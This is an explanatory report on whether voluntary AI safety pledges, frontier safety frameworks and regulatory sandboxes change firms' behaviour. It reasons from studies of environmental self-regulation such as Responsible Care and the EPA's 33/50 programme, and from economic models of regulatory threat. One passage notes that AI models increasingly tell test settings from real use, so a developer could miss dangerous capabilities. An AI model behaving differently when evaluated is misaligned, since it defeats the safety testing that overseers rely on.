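# Do voluntary frameworks and regulatory sandboxes change how AI firms handle safety?

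## What voluntary frameworks and sandboxes are, and what would count as changed behaviour

Governments that want companies to manage the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) can pass binding rules. They can also use voluntary measures, such as asking for public promises, publishing guidance, or inviting firms to test products under a regulator's supervision. These measures are older than the AI industry. Governments have run voluntary environmental programmes since the mid-1980s, and *Motivating Without Mandates* (Coglianese and Nash, 2016) puts their number at perhaps 200 in the United States and more than 300 in the European Union. Supervised testing schemes, called sandboxes, began in finance around 2015. AI companies and governments adopted both approaches in the following years.

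It is hard to establish whether voluntary frameworks and sandboxes change what a company does. A company can sign a promise and publish a policy without changing its behaviour, and it can also behave well for reasons unrelated to the promise.

### The instruments

Marchant's *“Soft Law” Governance of Artificial Intelligence* defines soft law as instruments that set out substantive expectations but that government cannot directly enforce. These include codes, pledges and guidelines. One example is the AI Risk Management Framework of the US standards agency NIST, which gives organisations voluntary advice on identifying and managing risks. In the database behind the Carnegie Council's *Why Soft Law is the Best Way to Approach the Pacing Problem*, governments set up more of these mechanisms than any other kind of body.

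A pledge is a public promise that a company makes to a government or alongside other companies, with no legal penalty for breaking it. In July 2023, for instance, seven companies promised the White House that they would red-team their models, which means having people attack them to find dangerous behaviour. Ee and O'Brien, in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, pointed out that the text left open how the results would affect decisions to release a model.

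A safety framework is a document in which an AI developer says how it will assess severe risks and what it will do when a model reaches a danger threshold. Most companies that write one are frontier developers, which build the most capable general-purpose models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes the core of these documents as "if-then commitments". For example, if tests show that a model could meaningfully help novices make and use a biological or chemical weapon, the developer will add security measures, limits on deployment and real-time monitoring. Some frameworks also contain a pause commitment, a promise to stop training or releasing models if safeguards fall short. Developers can rewrite all of these commitments at will. METR's *Published company policies*, an index kept by a research organisation that studies AI risk, lists nine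 versions of Anthropic's framework since September 2023.

A regulatory sandbox is a scheme in which a regulator lets selected firms test a product for a limited time under supervision, sometimes with rules relaxed. Britain's financial regulator ran an early one, and the European Union's AI Act brought the idea into AI law. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI regulatory sandboxes* (2026) gives the Act's definition of a sandbox as "a controlled framework set up by a competent authority" in which providers develop, train, validate and test an innovative system. Suppose a start-up has built software that ranks job applicants. Under Article 57 of the Act, the start-up and the authority would agree a written plan with safeguards. The start-up would then test the software under supervision, possibly on real applicants, before putting it on the market. The Act obliges every member state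 to have a sandbox, as FARI, a Brussels AI institute, notes, but no firm has to enter one.

### What each side gets

Coglianese and Nash find three main reasons why firms join voluntary programmes: to avoid or reduce the cost of regulation, to appeal to customers and other outsiders, and to act on their managers' own values. Some programmes have added rewards such as fewer routine inspections. Much of the attraction depends on regulatory threat, meaning how likely firms think it is that binding rules will follow if voluntary action fails. A sandbox gives firms an official's reading of unclear rules and sometimes an exemption from them. The Regulatory Review's *Will AI Regulatory Sandboxes Work?* (2026) adds that participants in the EU scheme can use documents from the test to help show that they comply with the Act.

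Voluntary programmes appeal to regulators because they are quick to set up, cost little and provide information. An agency can often start one without waiting for a legislature, and the members supply much of the paperwork. *Bridging soft and hard law in AI governance*, from BIICL, a British institute of comparative law, likens soft law to a "living laboratory" in which governments try out ideas such as risk assessments before writing them into statute. Sandboxes should also produce regulatory learning, in which regulators use what they observe to change rules, guidance or supervision.

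Coglianese and Nash report that the US Environmental Protection Agency spent about $352 million on its voluntary programmes in 2006. They also record a worry that a programme can give the impression that someone is dealing with the problem, and so relieve politicians of the need to regulate. Postponing binding rules, the benefit many firms want most, may do the public more harm than any other benefit a programme could offer them.

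### Four levels of evidence

Claims that a programme "worked" can rest on very different facts. The table separates four levels, using the example of an invented developer that promises to test whether its models can help people make biological weapons.

| Level of evidence | What an observer would see | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| The firm signed | The developer puts its name to the promise | Whether anyone at the firm acted on it |
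| It published a document | A safety framework describes the tests and the threshold | Whether staff run the tests, and whether a bad result can stop a release |
| Its practice changed | Staff run tests that they did not run before, and managers delay a model that fails | Whether the tests detect the danger |
| Harm or risk fell | Fewer people can get usable help towards a weapon | Whether the promise was the cause |

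Most research on AI companies is based on documents. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) grades twelve frameworks against 65 criteria to assess what each commits its company to do. A company could get a perfect grade and still ignore its framework. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to measuring conduct, because it looks for public evidence that signatories did what they promised. But it relies on the companies' own disclosures, and a score of zero means only that the researchers found no sufficient documentation. The scores can therefore miss excellent security that a company keeps private and give credit for practices that nobody outside has checked.

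Finding out whether a firm does what its documents say usually takes third-party verification, a check of the firm's conduct by someone it does not control. Voluntary programmes have often lacked the data for such a check. *Challenges in Evaluating Voluntary Environmental Programs* (Harrison, 2002) cites a European Commission study of 137 voluntary agreements, of which 118 did not require firms to report their monitoring results and 47 required no monitoring at all. Without such data, evaluators tend to rely on what they can count, such as meetings held or members recruited.

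Bromley and Powell (2012), in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, distinguish two gaps between these levels, one between policy and practice and one between means and ends. A firm with a gap between policy and practice engages in symbolic compliance, which means it publicly adopts a commitment without changing what it does. To show this, an investigator would need the published policy and evidence from inside the firm, such as test logs, staffing records and release decisions, that work went on as before. Internal evidence is necessary because a firm may change its practice without publishing proof.

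A gap between means and ends is harder to spot, because the firm does everything it promised and the harm continues. Bromley and Powell think this gap is the more common and consequential of the two, and expect it where people cannot easily see how an activity relates to its goal. AI safety testing fits that description. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish test settings from real use, so a developer could run every test it promised and still miss a dangerous capability.

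### Additionality and selection

A programme should get credit only for changes in a firm's conduct that would not have happened without it. This effect is called additionality, and it has to be estimated because nobody can observe what the firm would have done otherwise. Harrison sets out three baselines, from easiest to hardest to establish. The first is the firm's performance in an earlier year. The second is business as usual, meaning what the firm would have done over the same period without the programme, given market pressure, cost savings and other laws. The third is what would have happened under a different policy, such as binding regulation. Additionality is measured against business as usual. The comparison with regulation also matters, because a programme can produce a small real improvement and still leave the public worse off if it displaced a rule that would have achieved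 more.

The most common source of error is the selection effect, a difference between members and non-members that existed before the members joined. *Evaluating Voluntary Climate Programs in the US*, by Morgenstern, Pizer and Shih, notes that the decision to participate may not be random and may be correlated with the outcome the researcher wants to explain.

In an invented example, the 20 safest of 100 firms average 4 serious failures a year, and the other 80 average 10. A government launches a safety programme, and the 20 safest firms join, but the programme has no effect. A year later, members still average 4 failures and non-members 10. Anyone who compares the two groups will find that members have 60% fewer failures, and may well credit the programme for the difference.

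Comparing each firm with its own past removes this error. Members had 4 failures before and have 4 now, so the estimated effect is zero, which is correct. This comparison can mislead when something else changes at the same time. Suppose better testing tools reach the whole industry and every firm has one fewer failure. Members go from 4 to 3, and the programme seems to have prevented one failure per firm. The usual remedy, which economists call difference-in-differences, is to subtract the change among non-members. They went from 10 to 9, so the estimate returns to zero.

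Subtracting the non-members' change from the members' change assumes that, without the programme, failures would have changed by the same amount in both groups. That may not be true of very different firms. If the new tools cut failures by a quarter everywhere and the programme has no effect, members drop from 4 failures per firm to 3, while non-members drop from 10 to 7.5. The programme would then look harmful by 1.5 failures per firm.

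Comparing early entrants with later ones avoids this problem. Suppose 10 of the 20 safest firms join immediately and the other 10 join two years later. During those two years, both groups consist of firms that wanted to join, and the new tools bring both from 4 to 3. The difference between them is zero, whether the tools cut failures by a fixed number or by a proportion.

The comparison also fails if when a firm joined depends on how safe it already was, as may have happened with the White House pledges. Wang and colleagues found that the seven companies that signed in July 2023 scored 69.0% on average, against 44.6% for the eight that signed that September. Both groups had had more than 15 months to publish evidence. The researchers hypothesise that the July group's business practices fitted the commitments better.

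Selection can also make a programme look less effective than it is. Harrison recounts a dispute over energy conservation programmes of the 1970s. Some analysts held that studies would overstate the benefits, because the volunteers were those for whom saving energy was cheapest. Another replied that studies would understate them, because the volunteers had the most to gain and would have done less than non-members if left alone. Harrison sides with the first view where a programme pays no subsidy, as is usually the case for AI pledges. Still, Coglianese and Nash find that firms joining environmental programmes tended to have higher toxic releases than those that stayed out, so the safest firms do not always join first. Only data from before the programme can settle whether selection makes its effect look larger or smaller.

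### Regulatory capture

Regulatory capture concerns the regulator rather than firms, as the errors above do, and occurs when a regulator comes to serve the firms it oversees at the public's expense. In *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) give a two-part test: the policy outcome must be against the public interest, and industry influence must have caused it. A bad rule that officials wrote without industry influence is therefore not capture, nor is heavy lobbying that leads to a good rule or has no effect.

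Evidence about methods of influence is common, but evidence about outcomes is not. The University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how 'Big AI' influences AI laws and oversight* describes 27 patterns of corporate capture that researchers identified in news articles, which tells us more about methods than outcomes. What counts as the public interest is also disputed. In 17 interviews, Wei and colleagues asked AI policy experts what regulation should achieve and collected 14 different goals. In early 2024, most of those experts did not think that US policy on general-purpose AI was captured.

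The question is especially acute for sandboxes because they put officials and firms in close contact for months. Harrison, drawing on the regulation scholars Ayres and Braithwaite, warns that the conditions that foster cooperation also foster capture. If a regulator relaxed a rule after a sandbox test, the change alone wouldn't show whether it came from regulatory learning or capture. An investigator would also need to know what the test revealed, who argued for the change, and whether it benefited customers or only the participating firms.

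### Why AI is hard to measure

There are so few firms to compare that a single unusual one can swing any average. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, sixteen companies agreed at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to publish safety frameworks, four more joined later, and twelve had published one. The invented example had 80 outsiders and two groups of ten entrants, but here the later group has only four companies, and most outsiders do not build comparable models.

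Comparing a developer with its own past is also difficult, because its products change so fast. A framework might lead a company to double its safety testing while its new models become far more dangerous. The risk the company poses would then rise even though its conduct had improved.

Most of the relevant conduct is also private. Developers know which problems arose in training and how their models performed in internal tests, but they disclose only part of this. Bengio and colleagues note that leading companies use more capable systems internally than those they sell, and that there are no standardised external audits of whether developers follow their frameworks.

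Finally, the worst harms are too rare for a count of them to show whether a programme works. Suppose twelve developers each have a 1% chance a year of causing a catastrophe. A programme that halved that chance to 0.5% would be a great success, but the probability of five years without a catastrophe would rise only from about 55% to about 74%. Five years without a catastrophe would therefore be too little evidence to conclude that the programme had worked.

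Other dangerous industries deal with this by recording lesser accidents and near misses, which happen often enough to count. AI has few such records. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) assessed 24 countries and found that fewer than 30% had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. Researchers who study pollution have had better data, because some governments require factories to publish what they discharge, whether or not the factories have joined a voluntary programme.

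## 1988 to 2013: voluntary programmes against pollution

In the United States, that public record is the Toxics Release Inventory (TRI). Since 1987, manufacturing plants with at least ten full-time employees have had to report their yearly releases of any listed toxic chemical they handle in more than a set quantity. Researchers can therefore compare members of a voluntary programme with non-members on the same measure, both before and after the programme began.

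### Responsible Care

In 1984 gas leaked from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed thousands of people. The accident damaged the whole chemical industry's reputation, because most of the public did not distinguish one chemical company from another. The US trade body, then called the Chemical Manufacturers Association, responded with a code of conduct named Responsible Care. The association's members ratified the code in October 1989, and every company had to adopt it to remain a member.

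King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), count more than 100 management practices in the code. These covered how a company organised itself, and none set a level of emissions. In principle, a company could meet the pollution requirement with a scheme to use less office paper. Each company assessed its own progress, and its chief executive signed the result. No outsider had to check it. The association had never expelled a member for falling short, and one of its board members described the approach as gentle, with no force behind it.

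To find out what the code achieved, King and Lenox collected TRI reports for 1987 to 1996 from 3,606 chemical plants belonging to about 1,500 firms. About 130 of the firms were members in 1990 and 160 in 1996. The researchers weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They also worked out what a plant of a given size and branch of the industry would normally emit, and scored each plant against that norm.

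Members tended to be large, well-known firms, and they polluted more than was typical in their industry. Dirtier firms may have joined partly because they had more to gain from the protection membership offered. After an accident, a member could cite the code as evidence that it had followed accepted practice.

After 1990, firms outside Responsible Care increased their yearly rate of emission cuts by about 11 percentage points, while members increased theirs by about 2. The difference-in-differences estimate is therefore that members' yearly rate of cuts rose by about 9 points less than non-members'. The industry's total toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the decade, so the total alone could have made the programme look successful.

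King and Lenox are more confident that the programme did not help than that it did harm. When they used only data from 1990 onwards and compared each firm with itself over time, the gap between members and non-members was no longer statistically significant. However, that test relies on firms that joined or left during those years, and few did. King and Lenox also suggest that the programme may have turned critics' attention towards non-members, who then cleaned up faster. If so, a comparison with non-members would not show that benefit.

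In *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger thought that the earlier study had not dealt properly with selection. If firms joined because they were finding it hard to cut pollution, they would have lagged behind with or without the code. To address this, they used an instrumental variable, which is something that makes firms more likely to join the programme but does not itself affect the outcome. Their instrument relied on the fact that whole companies join, while pollution comes from individual plants. If Dow Chemical faces local pressure over a plant in New Jersey, for example, it becomes more likely to join Responsible Care, which would also cover its Louisiana plant. The pressure in New Jersey gives Dow no direct reason to clean up in Louisiana, so a change in the Louisiana plant's emissions can count as an effect of membership.

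This reasoning fails if Dow develops a cleaner process in New Jersey and then installs it in Louisiana. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger ran statistical tests of their instruments to guard against such links. In an early version of the study, covering 2,735 plants from 1988 to 2001, membership did not reduce pollution per employee, and some estimates showed a rise of 7 to 9% in toxicity-weighted air pollution. In the version published in 2013, which covered 3,278 plants, members' toxicity-weighted pollution was 15.9% higher than that of comparable plants outside the programme. Pollution across the whole sample was falling by about 4% a year, so membership set plants back by roughly four years.

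The same two researchers found a much more favourable result on accidents in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013). They followed 2,963 plants over the same years, again using an instrumental variable, and estimated that membership prevented 2.99 accidents per 100 plants a year, a fall of 69.3%. When they instead matched member plants with similar non-member plants, the estimate fell to 0.66 per 100, less than a quarter of the size. The evidence that membership reduces accidents is therefore stronger than the evidence on how much. Even the smaller estimate implies savings of $180 million a year.

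An explosion destroys the company's own plant and injures its staff, so advice on preventing accidents is worth following even if nobody checks. Much of the damage from routine emissions falls on other people, so a company that cuts emissions further than the law requires may pay for a benefit that goes mostly to its neighbours. This difference fits the two sets of results, though neither study tested it directly.

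### Adding outside certification

Critics had long complained that nobody could tell whether members of Responsible Care followed its code. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2014), in *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*, report that the Public Interest Research Group, a campaign organisation, telephoned 192 Responsible Care plants in 1992 and asked nine questions about policies that the programme required members to make public. Only 58% of the plants responded, and 17% of those answered every question. The association introduced reviews by industry peers in 1996, but when the campaigners repeated the survey in 1998, only a quarter of plants were willing and able to share the required information.

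From 2005 the association, by then renamed the American Chemistry Council, made third-party verification compulsory. Accredited auditors had to certify every member's management system by the end of 2007, and members had to renew the certificate every three years. The change made a useful test because it applied to all members at roughly the same time but not to non-members.

Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, studied how certification affected emissions from 821 chemical plants between 1996 and 2010. They compared the change at member plants with the change at other plants, and used instrumental variables to allow for selection. On average, certification had no statistically discernible effect. Li and colleagues compared accidents at 1,460 plants between 1995 and 2010 in a similar way and also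 found no significant effect. The result held for all work-related accidents, those that involved a breach of the code, and fatal ones.

These findings do not show that outside checks are useless. The auditors examined whether a company had a system for setting and pursuing environmental goals, not whether it kept emissions to a set level. A company could pass with a well-run system and modest goals, which is the gap between means and ends that Bromley and Powell describe. Auditors can also add little when they confirm that a company does what the law already demands. Li and colleagues note that, by 2002, the association itself recognised that US regulation had caught up with the code's requirements.

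By then the reduction in accidents had faded too. Li and colleagues found that membership did not significantly reduce accidents between 1995 and 2010. They suggest that only early members benefited, or that the rest of the industry caught up as good practice spread.

Responsible Care still operates. The American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2025) reports that nearly 1,200 plants have outside audits and that hazardous air pollutants have fallen 6% since 2017. Both figures cover only members, so they do not show how much of the fall would have happened without the programme.

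### 33/50, a pledge with a number in it

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) started its 33/50 programme in 1991. Its goals were to cut national releases and transfers of 17 toxic chemicals by 33% by 1992 and by 50% by 1995, compared with 1988. Officials wrote first to the chief executives of the biggest polluters and later to thousands of other companies. About 1,300 companies joined, which together had produced over 60% of the 1988 emissions. Companies did not have to set numerical targets and could drop out without penalty. In return for joining, they got good publicity, including a certificate of appreciation.

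The EPA announced that the country had reached the 50% goal in 1994, a year early. But the baseline was 1988, so the total included three years of cuts made before the programme existed.

Two economists named Khanna took different sides in the dispute that followed. Madhu Khanna and Damon (1999), in *EPA's voluntary 33/50 Program*, studied firms in the chemical industry and corrected for the fact that firms chose whether to join. They found that joining led to a statistically significant fall in toxic releases between 1991 and 1993. Members earned less on their investments at the time, but their expected long-run profits rose. The lower returns suggest that members did some costly work and that their pledges were not purely symbolic.

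Vidovic and Neha Khanna (2007), in *Can voluntary pollution prevention programs fulfill their promises?*, examined firms from 19 industry groups and attributed the decline to a trend independent of the programme. Emissions of the 17 chemicals were falling throughout these years, including among non-members. Innes and Sam (2008) summarise the argument in *Voluntary Pollution Reductions*: the programme's apparent effect disappears once the analysis accounts for this general fall.

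Publicity may have contributed to the trend, since the TRI had only just begun to list emissions by company name. *A Voluntary Approach to Environmental Regulation*, in Resources magazine, recounts that firms featured prominently in an advertisement about polluters went straight to the EPA and pledged to improve. Many of the 17 chemicals were also due to come under binding air-pollution rules later in the decade, so some members may have been preparing for those rules.

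*Is Voluntary Pollution Abatement in the Absence of a Carrot or Stick Effective?* (Vidovic and Khanna, 2011) returned to the question with data on individual plants. Its raw figures show that the answer depends heavily on which firms and plants a researcher includes.

| Comparison, 1991 to 1995 | Cut by those that joined | Cut by those that did not |
|---|---|---|
| 368 publicly owned firms | 42.4% | 43.6% |
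| All 7,430 firms in the EPA's data | 41.8% | 30.4% |
| 2,034 plants whose publicly owned parent firms had joined | 46.3% | 42.8% |
| All 6,811 plants whose parent firms had joined | 52.3% | 39.5% |

The first row suggests that the programme had no effect, and the second that it had a considerable effect. Neither row adjusts for differences between participants and non-participants.

For their main analysis, Vidovic and Khanna used the 2,034 plants in the third row. All belonged to companies that had joined the programme, but only 126 had made their own commitment. The EPA publicised companies rather than individual plants, so a plant gained little by signing up. Vidovic and Khanna wanted to see whether a pledge with almost no reward would still change conduct. They concluded that it did not, and that the plants had cut emissions for other reasons.

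The evidence for that conclusion is weaker than it sounds. In one of the three main versions of the analysis, which accounts for government inspections, plants that signed up had significantly lower emissions. In another, the estimate is compatible with anything from a three-quarters fall in a plant's emissions to a rise of more than a quarter. And if a company responded to its pledge by cleaning up all its plants, including those that had not signed up, comparing the two groups would hide the improvement.

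Bi and Khanna, in *Reassessment of the impact of the EPA's voluntary 33/50 program* (2012), also used plant-level data and found that participants reduced releases significantly faster than non-participants. The effect weakened when they recorded participation by company instead of by plant. Vidovic and Khanna applied a similar method to their own data and found that participants appeared, if anything, to have polluted more. After more than a decade of research using public data from compulsory reporting, it remains unsettled whether 33/50 had an effect, though a large effect across all members looks unlikely.

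### ISO 14001 and the choice to face an auditor

ISO 14001 is a standard for environmental management from the International Organization for Standardization. To be certified, a company must set up a system for managing its environmental effects and let an outside auditor examine it. Like Responsible Care, the standard sets no limit on emissions. The auditor's findings do not have to be made public.

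The research on it is more encouraging. In the 2013 conference draft of their certification study, Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado name Potoski and Prakash (2005) and Toffel (2006) as the most systematic comparisons of certified and uncertified plants over time. The two papers used different methods, and both found that certified plants reduced their emissions more. Potoski and Prakash concluded that outside audits can make firms keep their commitments even when the public never sees the results.

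However, Vidovic and colleagues also cite a 2005 study by King and others, which found that certification was a sign that a company was working on its management system but was not associated with lower emissions. Several of the earliest favourable studies relied on questionnaires, some answered by the managers who had probably chosen the standard.

The association modelled its 2005 certification requirement on ISO 14001, but the results differed. One possible explanation is that companies choose whether to seek ISO certification, and those already planning to cut pollution may be more willing to be audited. Potoski and Prakash, and Toffel, tried to correct for this, but no statistical correction is guaranteed to capture managers' intentions. Responsible Care required every member to be certified. Its results are therefore better evidence of what happens when an existing programme adds compulsory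 audits, while the ISO studies are better evidence about firms that volunteer for them.

### Inspections and the threat of penalties

Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, followed US industrial facilities subject to the Clean Air Act from 1993 to 2003 to see whether those that promised to police themselves did so. Facilities were more likely to keep the promise when regulators closely watched them and their competitors. They were less likely to keep it when they had made it under an explicit threat of sanctions, or when they had a poor record of obeying the law. The last result is a problem for voluntary programmes, because the firms that most need to improve are the least likely to keep their promises.

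Governments often reward members with fewer inspections, the opposite of what this finding supports. Innes and Sam found that regulators shifted their attention from 33/50 participants towards non-participants, although the programme had not formally promised this. Under Mexico's Clean Industry Program, a certified company can in effect delay inspections and possible fines. This can still be sensible policy. *The Informational Role of Voluntary Certification* (2013) presents evidence from Mexico that certification helps regulators direct their effort to where it is most useful. Such a programme can benefit the public through better inspections elsewhere, even if its members behave as before, provided that the certificate is a reliable signal and inspectors use the time they save.

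The nuclear industry had a stricter arrangement. Its self-regulatory body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, assessed power companies and could pass its findings to the federal regulator. King and Lenox report that it did so twice, and that in one case the regulator ordered a shutdown. Joseph Rees credits the institute with greatly reducing the risk of accidents and calls the regulator a "gorilla in the closet". His evidence is a case study of one industry, without a comparison group. Nuclear companies also competed little with each other, which made it easier for them to cooperate.

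The table compares the programmes for which researchers had both members and non-members to study.

| Programme | Outside audit | Sanction | Public data on results | Regulatory threat or reward | Findings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible Care before 2005 | None required | Expulsion possible, but not used | TRI | Fear of new rules after Bhopal | Pollution no better, perhaps worse; fewer accidents at first |
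| Responsible Care from 2005 | Compulsory, of management systems | Members must hold a certificate | TRI | Law already covered much of the code | No detectable extra effect on emissions or accidents |
| 33/50 | None | None | TRI | Air-pollution rules on the way; less attention from inspectors | Disputed |
| ISO 14001 in the US | Required, of management systems | No certificate without an audit | TRI, but audit findings can stay private | None built in | Mostly favourable for plants that chose it |

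Andrew King concludes in *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* (Tuck School of Business) that effective programmes rely on impartial checks on compliance, together with pressure from campaigners or the threat of regulation. The nuclear case and Responsible Care's failure in its early years both fit this view. But there are only a handful of programmes, and they differ in so many ways that nobody can tell how much of the nuclear industry's success came from the audits and how much from the regulator's power to close a plant.

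Outside audit is the only feature in the table that changed during a programme and for which researchers have data from before and after the change. They have had no chance to test real penalties this way, because Responsible Care never used its penalties and 33/50 had none. Public data cannot explain the differences between programmes, since the TRI covered American plants in all of them. The TRI may well have pushed all these plants to cut emissions, but comparing members with non-members cannot detect an effect that is equal for both. The same comparison is also poorly suited to measuring the threat of regulation, because new rules usually apply to a whole industry. Economists have mostly studied that threat through formal models.

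Weak goals may also be part of the explanation. *Study: Voluntary Programs Fall Short of Expectations* (Environmental Protection magazine, 2008) reported on a review by Darnall and Sides that pooled nine earlier studies. Darnall linked the disappointing results to vague targets and argued that specific, challenging goals lead to better performance. The history of 33/50 suggests a qualification, because its national goal was specific but no company was responsible for a share of it.

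### How far AI has an equivalent of emissions data

King and Lenox write that their study would be "almost impossible" in many industries, because few have such elaborate public reporting. The Toxics Release Inventory (TRI) is compulsory, uses common units, covers firms that did not join the voluntary programmes, and began before the programmes being studied. No dataset on AI developers' conduct has all four features, so a similar study of AI would be hard.

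Voluntary disclosures are poor evidence of what companies do. Vidovic and Khanna studied a twenty-year-old programme because they distrusted the data on newer ones, which came from the participants. They cite Kim and Lyon, who found that companies disclosed strategically when they volunteered to report greenhouse gas reductions to the US government. Studies of AI pledges have the same problem when they score companies on what they choose to publish, as Wang and colleagues' study does.

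Outsiders can measure some of what AI developers do. Anyone with access to released models can test how often they help with dangerous requests, using the same questions for models from companies that signed a pledge and companies that did not. If older models remain available, the comparison can also cover the period before the pledge. Such testing has one advantage over the TRI, which depends on factories to report their own emissions. But outside tests miss models that a developer uses only internally, and they don't measure security or how managers decide on a release.

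AI also has no agreed way to weight harms by severity. A factory could reduce the total tonnage it released by replacing a mild chemical with a smaller amount of a much more poisonous one, and toxicity weights let researchers detect this. No accepted scale compares a model that writes convincing scam emails with one that occasionally helps with a biological weapon, so a developer's total of unsafe answers could fall while the danger rose.

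With so few AI developers, even accidents well short of a catastrophe might be too rare for researchers to measure a pledge's effect. The most favourable estimate for Responsible Care, that it prevented 2.99 accidents per 100 plants, or 69.3%, implies about 4.3 per 100 plants a year without it. Researchers could detect the change because they observed almost 3,000 plants. Twelve AI developers with the same accident rate would have about one accident every two years between them. If a pledge reduced that rate by 69.3%, they would have about one every six years, and it could take decades to distinguish the improvement from luck.

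## 1998 to 2021: theories of when a firm keeps a promise it could break

With so little data on AI developers, much of the thinking about their promises starts from theory. Economists and game theorists have worked out four reasons a company might do costly safety work that no law requires. It may fear a law, hope to prevent one, want to stand out from less careful firms, or expect its rivals to do the same. Each reason implies different conditions under which the company would stop.

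### The threat of a law

In the simplest theory, firms act voluntarily to avoid a mandate. *Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (Segerson and Miceli, 1998) models a regulator that offers a polluting firm an agreement. If the firm refuses, the legislature may pass a law.

In a simplified version, the law would cost the firm M and has a probability p of passing. Refusing the agreement costs the firm p times M on average, so it will volunteer work costing up to that amount. If M is $100 million, the firm will volunteer up to $30 million of work when p is 30%, but only up to $5 million when p is 5%.

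The regulator may gain from such a deal too, because an agreement removes the risk that no law passes. Suppose the law would require a cut of 100 tonnes, and that the cost rises with the square of the cut, so that half the cut costs a quarter as much. A 30% chance of the law gives an expected cut of 30 tonnes, but the firm's expected cost of $30 million would pay for a certain cut of about 55 tonnes. Any agreement between 30 and 55 tonnes therefore gives the regulator a larger cut than it could expect from legislation, at a lower expected cost to the firm. Segerson and Miceli (1997), in *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection*, show that a bargain of this kind always exists when there is only one firm, and that a higher chance of legislation generally produces a larger cut.

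*Negotiating a Voluntary Agreement When Firms Self-Regulate* (Fleckinger and Glachant, 2010) uses a more general rule that allows for work the firm has already committed to. A firm already committed to spending $10 million will accept an agreement costing up to $37 million when p is 30%, and up to $14.5 million when p is 5%. At most $27 million of the spending is additional in the first case and $4.5 million in the second. When the threat is weak, an agreement can therefore look substantial even though it consists mostly of work the firm would have done anyway.

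The rule assumes that the firm cares only about average cost, that the regulator drops the law in return for the agreement, and that the firm then keeps the agreement. The last assumption is a strong one, because if p falls from 30% to 5% after the firm has signed, and the firm is free to withdraw, by the same arithmetic it would cut its spending to $5 million. When there are several firms, the law would apply to all of them, so each would like the others to do the work that prevents it. Segerson and Miceli find that this makes an agreement less likely.

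Expensive voluntary work that continued for years with no law in prospect would be evidence against the theory. *Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (Lyon and Maxwell, 2000) describes American programmes that come close to this. None of the current and former Environmental Protection Agency officials interviewed for the paper thought that threats had been important in creating the programmes. The agency typically used such programmes where it had no legal authority to act. President Clinton's climate programmes, for example, followed the defeat of his proposed energy tax in 1993. Johnson & Johnson joined several of them and received technical advice, free software and databases of suppliers. But the programmes mostly promoted energy savings that many firms could make cheaply, so they are evidence that firms will join a programme without a threat, but not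 that firms will do expensive work without one.

### Heading off the law

A firm can also act before anyone offers it a deal. Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000) argue in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* that if an industry cleans up enough by itself, the extra improvement from a law may no longer justify the cost of campaigning for one.

Lyon and Maxwell's *Preempting Uncertain Regulatory Threats* (2004) sets out a simple model of this. An industry chooses a voluntary cut in pollution, and an environmental group then decides whether to campaign for a law. The table applies the model's formulas to the same invented law, which requires a cut of 100 tonnes at a cost of $100 million. The group considers the cost of a campaign equal to the benefit of cutting 4 tonnes, so it campaigns only if the chance of success times the extra tonnes the law would cut, beyond the voluntary cut, is more than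 4.

| Chance that the law passes | Voluntary cut needed to deter the campaign | Cost of that cut | Expected cost of doing nothing | Industry's best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20 tonnes | $4 million | $5 million | Cut 20 tonnes |
| 50% | 92 tonnes | $85 million | $50 million | Do nothing |
| 95% | 96 tonnes | $92 million | $95 million | Cut 96 tonnes |

Raising the chance of a law from 5% to 50% eliminates the voluntary cut, whereas under the p times M rule it would make the firm willing to do ten times as much. The two models differ because Segerson and Miceli's regulator can promise to drop the law in exchange for a partial cut. In Lyon and Maxwell's model nobody can make that promise, so a firm wastes money on any cut too small to stop the campaign. Governments that want voluntary action therefore can't assume that a stronger threat always produces more of it.

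Pre-emption can be good for the public. In the first row of the table, a campaign would achieve a cut of 5 tonnes on average, while the industry makes a guaranteed cut of 20 tonnes. Lyon and Maxwell's 2000 paper similarly finds that a regulator that wants the best result for society lets an industry pre-empt a tax only when the voluntary action leaves society better off than pursuing the tax would.

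This result depends on the 2004 model's assumption that the industry cannot undo its voluntary work. That assumption is reasonable for a filter on a chimney but poor for a company's safety policy, which the company can rewrite after the campaign for it ends. The campaigners would then have to pay for a second campaign.

Fleckinger and Glachant identify another way pre-emption can harm the public. In their model, the regulator can raise the chance of a law by, for example, gathering evidence for legislators. The firm first makes a modest improvement, so the regulator has less to gain from a law and puts less effort into it. This weakens the threat, and the firm negotiates a softer agreement. Suppose a $4 million improvement lowers the chance of a law from 30% to 20%. The most the firm will accept in the later negotiation then falls from $30 million to about $23 million. If the regulator could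 legislate but not negotiate, the same early improvement would benefit the public.

Lyon and Maxwell point out that an industry will clean up early to avoid a tax but has no reason to do so to avoid a subsidy. A government that replaces the prospect of a tax with a voluntary programme that offers help may therefore get less cleanup than the industry would have done on its own.

Maxwell and colleagues report evidence that firms reduced toxic releases when the threat of regulation grew. They measured the threat indirectly, by membership of conservation groups. Places with many conservationists may also have customers and employees who dislike pollution, and firms may have been responding to them. A more direct test would be whether legislators and campaigners were then less likely to pursue industries that had improved. If they were not, pre-emption would be a poor explanation of why firms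 volunteer.
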